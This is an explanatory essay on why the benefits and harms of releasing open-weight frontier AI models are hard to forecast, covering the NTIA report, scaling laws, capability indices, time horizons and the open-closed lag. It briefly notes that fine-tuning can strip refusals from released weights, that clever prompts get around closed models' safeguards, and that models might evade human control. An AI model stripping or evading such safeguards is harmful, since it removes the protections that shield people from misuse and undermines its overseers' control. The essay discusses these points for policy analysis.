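# Why the effects of open-weight frontier AI models are hard to forecast

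## The question, and what an answer would have to predict

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own machines, and outsiders can use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and they generally trail the best American closed models.

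Governments would like to know whether publishing the weights of a very capable model will do more good than harm before it happens, since nobody can undo it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, reported that it could not tell, because models were changing too fast for anyone to infer the effects of later models from current ones. The forecast is difficult because it depends on several unknowns, and the errors in estimating them multiply.

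The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model. When somebody types a prompt, software combines it with the weights in a long series of arithmetic operations to produce a response. Developers set the numbers by training the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, which is the expensive part. Anyone who has the finished file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

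"Open" therefore requires less here than it does in "open-source software". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the code and training data private and the licence forbids some uses. Some arrangements fall between open and closed. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later (a staged release).

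### What changes once the weights are out

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models. The most obvious is wide access, though the largest models need specialised hardware and some skill to run. Legal restrictions limit access less effectively than these practical requirements do. Meta tried to control who received its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but the weights leaked online within weeks.

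Modification matters more. Users can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), store its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines, remove parts of it, or merge it with other models. All of this costs far less than training from scratch. Fine-tuning can teach a model a language missing from its original training data, but it can also remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. People also get around the safeguards of closed models with clever prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. But these developers decide what kinds of fine-tuning to allow, and can change the rules later.

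A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. This privacy also makes monitoring weak, since the developer can't see what users do with the model. Companies that rent out computing power could restore some visibility, because the largest models usually run in commercial data centres and dedicated hosting services know which models they host, but these companies can't see copies running on people's own machines.

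The forecast matters because releasing a model's weights can't be undone. When the French company Mistral AI published a model called Mixtral 8x7B, it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. NTIA's *Background* chapter gives this as an example of why removing a file from a website achieves little once people have copies. Strong supporters of openness accept the point. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with well over a hundred signatories from the technology industry, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A closed developer who discovers a mistake can tighten a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but an open developer can't do this for copies people already have, so it has to judge the effects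 correctly before release.

None of the five properties is good or bad in itself. NTIA inferred from this that openness will probably increase both the benefits and the risks of these models. A forecast therefore has to estimate the balance between them.

### What NTIA found in 2024

NTIA took up the question on President Biden's instructions. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), cited both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial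 Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and allowed a month for responses.

NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events, and published the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024. The report's central finding, in the chapter *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, is that models "are evolving too rapidly", and extrapolating from current capabilities and limitations is too difficult, to conclude whether open models pose more marginal risks than benefits. "Marginal" means the difference that open release makes compared with closed models, other technologies and the weights already in circulation.

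NTIA also left two narrower questions unanswered. The first is whether open weights help cyber attackers more than they help research on defence. The second is whether they speed up safety research more than they create new ways to misuse or lose control of a model.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* makes a second claim, which is less famous but in one respect stronger. "Even if we could perfectly extrapolate model performance", NTIA wrote, quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would remain extremely difficult. On this view, better benchmarks and trend lines would not be enough to quantify them.

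These claims rest partly on the observation that most studies of what models can do examine models already released. Such studies supply a baseline but reveal little about a model that does not exist yet. NTIA worried that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the release that the restriction should have prevented.

The definition in the executive order is another reason, because it was becoming outdated within months. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which did not exist when Biden signed the order, has too few parameters to meet the definition. But according to NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter, it beat Llama 2 70B, which does meet it, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA also declined to discuss in depth the risk that models might evade human control, reasoning that the AI agents of the day could not do complex or open-ended work on their own. That is no longer true of agents,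 which supports the general point about extrapolation.

The last reason is that researchers can test what a model can do in a laboratory, but they cannot anticipate what millions of users will think of doing with it. In NTIA's example, a foreign agent who makes a deepfake video to disrupt an election is a problem, but the risk grows when high-school students everywhere can make deepfakes of their classmates.

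NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It was judging the evidence available in mid-2024, and relied in large part on what commenters and experts had told it. NTIA did not show that the forecast is impossible in principle, or say how large the uncertainty was. The policy setting has since changed, although the forecasting problem doesn't depend on it. A presidential order of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), told agencies to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

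### The chain of quantities

Anyone who wants to do better than NTIA has to predict five things.

1. **The frontier.** What will the most capable models be able to do by a given date?
2. **The lag.** How long after a closed model reaches some level of capability will an open-weight model reach it?
3. **Modification.** What can other people make of the released weights, with fine-tuning, tools and more computing power?
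4. **Conversion.** How does capability turn into actual harm and actual benefit, given everything else that an attack or a cure requires?
5. **The baseline.** How much of that harm and benefit would have come about anyway?

The frontier and the lag concern model performance, which researchers can at least measure as they go. According to Hedlin, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Modification is partly technical, but it also depends on what outsiders choose to do after the release, when the developer's own tests are over.

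People who agree about the technology can still disagree about conversion. The signatories of the Microsoft letter hold that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers have, and that openness lets many teams find and repair weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that it seemed at least as likely that the opposite would be true. His example was biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years to build and distribute. Both sides could accept the same benchmark scores for the same model and go on disagreeing. (They might both be right, too, one about software and the other about viruses.)

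The baseline is also hard to establish, because it depends on what other developers and governments decide. If one company keeps its weights private and a competitor publishes an equivalent model a month later, the first company has delayed open access to that level of capability by a month. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese open releases have continued despite repeated speculation that Beijing would stop them. But he points out that Xi Jinping, in the July 2026 speech that praised openness, also asked for "security and controllability". A forecast that an American restriction would change little because Chinese weights will always be available therefore depends on a prediction about Chinese politics.

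### How the errors combine

A small calculation shows how errors accumulate across a chain like this, making it much harder to forecast than any one of its links. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the uncertainty of all five links.

Suppose the extra harm from a release is the product of five factors, one for each link. Suppose also that each factor is uncertain by a factor of two, in the sense that about two times in three the truth lies between half the best guess and double it. In technical terms, the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the errors are independent, their variances on that scale add up, so the standard deviation of the whole product is √5 × ln 2, or about 1.55. Converted back into a multiple:

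exp(√5 × ln 2) ≈ 4.7

A best guess of 100 units of harm then corresponds to a range of about 21 to 470, with roughly a one in three chance that the true amount lies outside it.

A factor of two is reasonable for a single link. In early 2024, the Center for AI Policy told NTIA that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones, while the company Unlearn.AI estimated the delay at six months to a year. Meta and the research group EleutherAI said that no reliable general estimate was possible.

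Predicting one factor exactly would lower the multiple only from 4.7 to 4, because the other four would still be uncertain. Predicting both the frontier and the lag exactly, which is close to what NTIA meant by perfect extrapolation of performance, would lower it to about 3.3.

Benefits are also the product of a chain of factors, and the net effect of a release is that product minus the one for harm. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 300 units of benefit and 100 of harm. If all ten errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, harm still exceeds benefit about 31 per cent of the time. So a forecaster who believes that benefits are three times as large as harms may have only modest confidence that the net effect is positive.

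The ten errors are not fully independent, because harm and benefit share some causes. A stronger model that arrives sooner raises both. If the frontier and the lag multiply harm and benefit by exactly the same amounts, they drop out of the comparison, and the chance that harm exceeds benefit falls to about 26 per cent. Even a perfect prediction of the frontier and the lag would then not help a forecaster predict the *sign* of the net effect. Better performance forecasts would help predict the size and timing of the effects, but the sign would depend on modification, conversion and the baseline. This result gives some support to NTIA's second claim.

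Real errors may behave better or worse than this. If all five errors in one chain are in the same direction, perhaps because an over-excited view of AI influences every estimate, the multiple is 32 (2 to the fifth power) rather than 4.7. But a product is small if any factor in it is close to zero. If some kind of attack needs laboratory skills that no model can supply, the extra harm of that kind is small however capable frontier models become, and the forecaster no longer needs good estimates of the other factors. Firm knowledge that one factor is close to zero is therefore much more useful than a somewhat better estimate of a middling one.

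### Three broad responses

Governments have to adopt some policy in the meantime, if only by default. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter describes three options. A government could accept or actively promote openness, and leave industry, researchers and ordinary law to deal with harms as they appear. It could restrict the release of weights for models that pass a threshold, through a ban, a licence or a compulsory staged release. Or it could monitor while keeping the option to restrict release, which is what NTIA recommended.

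The argument among them flared up again in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best American models. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model's debut prompted the industry letter, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed. Amodei's position doesn't fit neatly into one category, because he opposes a ban on open weights as a class but wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wants those tests to determine whether open models carry extra risk.

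Each response depends on a different part of the chain. Release by default is safest if society can repair the harms downstream, which is an assumption about conversion. A threshold works only if developers abroad do not publish equivalent weights, so it depends on the baseline. Monitoring needs a lag long enough for a government to notice a dangerous capability in a closed model and act before the same capability appears in open weights.

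## Predicting what the best models will be able to do

To forecast the frontier, researchers usually pick a score that summarises how capable a model is, plot it against release dates, and extend the line. This has worked fairly well for predicting broad scores several months ahead, but it works much worse for the questions governments usually have, such as when a model will be able to break into a company's network without help. Much of the difference comes from how researchers construct the scores.

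### Prediction loss and scaling laws

A language model begins as a predictor of text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(correct token | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the n tokens of the test text. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 2 here, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

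Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more resources. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and summarised the results in a formula, or scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The fitted exponents α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28, so ten times as many parameters would divide the middle term by about 2.2 and leave the other two unchanged. Because returns diminish predictably, a developer can train several small models, fit the curve, and forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after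 pretraining.

But the formula contains no dates, so anyone forecasting the loss of the best model in 2028 also has to predict how much companies will spend by then and how much their training methods will improve.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with almost equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 scores 149, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a forecaster who watched only loss would have missed most of the progress in between.

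### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The alternative is to test finished models. Each test is useful only for a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 per cent, so the scores reveal little about how the models within each group differ. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gets around this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

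The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, uses the simplest version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided that enough other models link the tests together. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. It then drew straight trend lines through the record-setting models from OpenAI's o1 onwards.

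The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark with a steep slope saturates quickly, because scores go from poor to nearly perfect over a narrow range of capability. The index Epoch AI described in mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, and it has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

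*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, reports that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time. This is notable because the calculation used no information about dates or computing power. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

A straight line on this scale doesn't prove that capability grows steadily. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every available measure distorts capability, and that none has a unit that stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere. Epoch intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive at any level, but concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The damage a model could do is presumably one of those things.

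### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, uses a scale with more familiar units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. For each model METR fits a logistic curve:

p(success) = σ(b × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human completion time, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. If t equals h, the probability is one half. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at many of them. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take, not the time the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

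METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January using 228 tasks instead of 170. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

These figures agree surprisingly well with the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. (The two measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming tasks.)

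ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. But if the most skilled people METR timed tended to attempt the hardest tasks, the doubling time would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

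METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. METR's horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 4 minutes and 214 minutes, so the models in between crossed this easy stretch. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore be due to the tasks METR used.

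METR's scale is least dependable for long tasks, and therefore for the newest models, which matter most to a forecaster. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

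### How a smooth trend can hide an abrupt change

Suppose that an index rises by the same amount every year. What happens to the success rate on a single task?

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task 0.5 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 199), three successive 400-point gains raise its success rate to about 5 per cent, then 33 per cent, then 83 per cent.

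A tester who gives each model ten attempts would see no successes 95 per cent of the time with the first model, 61 per cent with the second, and less than 2 per cent with the third. To this tester, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the models improved at a constant rate. Running more attempts or giving partial credit would help, but both cost money, and a tester has to suspect that an ability is coming before paying to look for it.

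Long tasks make the effect stronger, because small errors accumulate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the chance of completing all 32 would be the per-step reliability raised to the 32nd power:

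| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 73% |

The two improvements in this table are about the same size in terms of odds, roughly 200 points each on CAISI's scale. Reducing a model's failure rate from one step in ten to one in a hundred turns it from an almost useless autonomous attacker into one that usually succeeds.

In real attacks, agents notice some of their mistakes and try again. If the 90 per cent agent got one independent second try at every failed step, its reliability per step would rise to 99 per cent and its chance of finishing would rise from 3 per cent to 73 per cent. Better tools or a larger computing budget could allow that second try without changing the model. But a step that a model cannot do at all blocks everything after it. On AISI's range, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude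 Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the trajectory whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

A few years ago, researchers argued over whether larger models' abilities can be predicted from smaller ones. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Their examples included arithmetic problems on which accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. If many abilities behaved like this, forecasting from current models would be nearly hopeless.

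Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a five-token answer right with probability about p^5. This is the calculation in the table above with fewer steps. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored the same outputs by the number of wrong characters or tokens, the improvement looked smooth. More than 90% of the supposedly emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules.

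Both papers were partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in scores often hides a quantity that changes smoothly, which forecasters can extrapolate. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the more realistic measure of whether a model can help someone cause harm, since an exploit with one wrong byte may do nothing.

Later work tried to predict jumps in accuracy from the loss, which changes more smoothly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a set of small models, used them to predict a bigger model's loss on a given task, and then converted that loss into accuracy with a second curve. Training the small models took about 1 per cent of the compute used for the two target models, and the predictions on four multiple-choice tasks were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The method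 succeeded on these tasks, but multiple-choice questions are about the easiest case to predict.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. All such methods also only predict what a model can do at the end of pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) cites Kaplan as reporting that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic produced large capability gains with almost no change in loss. A curve that converts loss into accuracy would not have predicted those gains.

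### Where the trends broke

Extending a line assumes that its slope will stay the same. Since 2024 it has changed at least once, and perhaps more often.

The clearest break in the trend came with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of capability, then scored each curve on how well it predicted the later data. On three of these measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, a single straight line did badly. The best description was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

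The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not targeted in their recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before the break, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in skills that are harder to check.

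A comment from late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, breaks the ECI down by company. Its pseudonymous author argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. On this reading, each company had one acceleration, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. The rival explanation for the later acceleration is that AI agents had begun to speed up AI research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can adopt a new method only once, while a feedback loop between better agents and faster research could keep accelerating progress.

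Scores from late 2026 are above the trend. GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 158.6 on the ECI. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for that model two days later, and Epoch soon found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The six-point excess equals about five months of progress at the old rate.

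Some of the excess may come from changes in the scale. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. An Epoch AI table that runs to May 2026 lists a late-2024 version of GPT-4o at 129 and o3 at 147. The scores that Lorica quoted in December were 127 and 149. If these are ECI scores for the same versions, the gap between the two models grew from 18 points to 22. In the spring, by contrast, two of Epoch's tables differed by less than a point for the same frontier models. A proper test would recompute the old trend on the new scale. Until somebody does that, the late-2026 scores suggest a faster trend, but they come from only two models.

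The steepest change is in loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss record and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten.

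It is unclear what this means for the next few years. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary research gains arrived together. If so, the company was catching up, and the steep slope should not last. Mowshowitz reads the data as evidence of accelerating progress, but also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out text is small.

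METR did not find a matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers suggested that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long outputs. Benchmark scores depend on both, so they can rise while loss stays flat. This would explain why capability grew steadily during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat, and why the sudden fall in loss did not come with an equally sudden rise in scores. It is a hypothesis from an unfinished note, but it fits GPT-4o and o3 well.

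For open-weight releases, the most important break in trend is in cyber ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and treated that as an upper bound on the doubling time. AISI also said not to read the report as a forecast. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and international warnings followed.

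Epoch's general index, the ECI, barely showed the jump. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, only two points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the true difference could be larger. But a two-point gain in seven weeks is almost exactly the usual pace, so April would have looked like an ordinary month to someone following the index. AISI also warns against projecting the jump forward, because its measurements of earlier open-weight models do not predict whether later ones will reproduce it.

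### What extrapolates well, and what does not

Forecasts of AI capabilities are most accurate when they extrapolate broad averages over short periods. The errors on dozens of benchmarks partly cancel, and even a wrong slope adds limited error over half a year. Epoch chose six months as the main test of its eight curves because a longer period would have left too little data. Several curves that accelerate in different ways did about equally well over six months, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. The choice among these curves hardly changes a forecast for the next few months, but it greatly changes one for several years ahead.

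According to METR, the data cannot show when growth will slow down, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential and small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a sensible choice for predicting next year's models, but it is of little help in predicting what models will do in 2030.

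Dates of thresholds are much more fragile. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), who re-examined METR's trend, quote its original prediction that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Suppose that a month of work is 167 hours, and start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Reaching the month then takes almost exactly five doublings. METR's three doubling times give three different dates:

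| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | 50% horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold | February 2027 |

The dates span nearly a year and a half solely because of where the trend line begins. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain, and using the top of its confidence interval instead of the bottom would bring the date forward by about nine months at the middle growth rate. A law that took effect when models could do a month of work would need a margin of at least this size, even if everyone agreed on what counts as a month of work.

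Extrapolating from software to other kinds of work adds uncertainty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons grew at similar rates in several fields but differed greatly in length. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a lag of about two years. Self-driving improved more slowly, at roughly 0.6 doublings a year.

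Particular skills are the hardest to predict, even within one field. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a benchmark that requires working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 41 per cent. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview, with 71 per cent against 66. Both scored above 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Nobody could have inferred these differences from a single capability score, and a model's ability to write browser exploits matters far more to a government than its average score.

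METR found the same unevenness among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's earlier estimate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average was easy to place on a trend line, but METR had to run the tasks to learn which ones GPT-5 could do.

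## Predicting when comparable open weights will appear

Researchers can measure the lag between a frontier model and a comparable open-weight model more directly than they can forecast the frontier, because both models exist by the time anyone compares them. Even so, estimates made in 2026 range from two to ten months, partly because the lag varies by skill and partly because researchers calculate it in different ways.

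### Months behind and points behind

Let C(s) be the best score that any closed model had reached by date s, and O(t) the best score of any open-weight model by date t. The lag can be a length of time, L, or a number of points, V:

L(t) = t − (first date s on which C(s) ≥ O(t))

V(t) = C(t) − O(t)

On a chart with dates along the bottom, L is the horizontal distance between the two curves and V is the vertical distance. If the closed frontier rises at a steady r points a year, then V = r × L.

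Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models were, on average, four months and 8 ECI points behind. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is a lag of nearly seven months rather than four.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats ties. It randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher would raise the average lag from four months to six, an increase equivalent to a little over two points. The 5 per cent rule can also make a model with few test results count as having caught up sooner, because its score is more uncertain.

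Uneven releases can easily account for the remaining month. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 points in Epoch's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November, about five months earlier. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points. K2.6's lag had grown by about a quarter in points, but by only 2 per cent in time.

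The lag in time also grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which keeps scores comparable over several years. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. An average lag over all days, like Epoch's, is therefore longer than the average lag on release days. If a new best open model appears every two months, always with the same lag at release, the difference is one month.

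All these figures give the age of closed capabilities that open models have already matched. A government studying a new closed model wants to know how long open weights will take to match it, which nobody can measure until it happens. An average can also omit abilities that open models are slow to acquire. Epoch AI's October 2025 study, for example, averaged only over score levels that both open and closed models had already reached.

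### One model, several lags

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. How far it appears to trail closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI and AISI both examined it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, also matched it with a closed model. The last column below gives the time between the closed model's release and GLM-5.2's.

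| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, and CAISI's cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.7 months |

AISI's published estimate of four to seven months combines its two rows. The short tasks are the firmer evidence. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level, although only eight of the tasks were at the expert level. AISI had fewer simulated networks and treats the comparison from them as weaker. But attacking a simulated network is closer to a real attack, because the model has to sustain a long plan.

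DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than that range suggests. It was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI says its set-up probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

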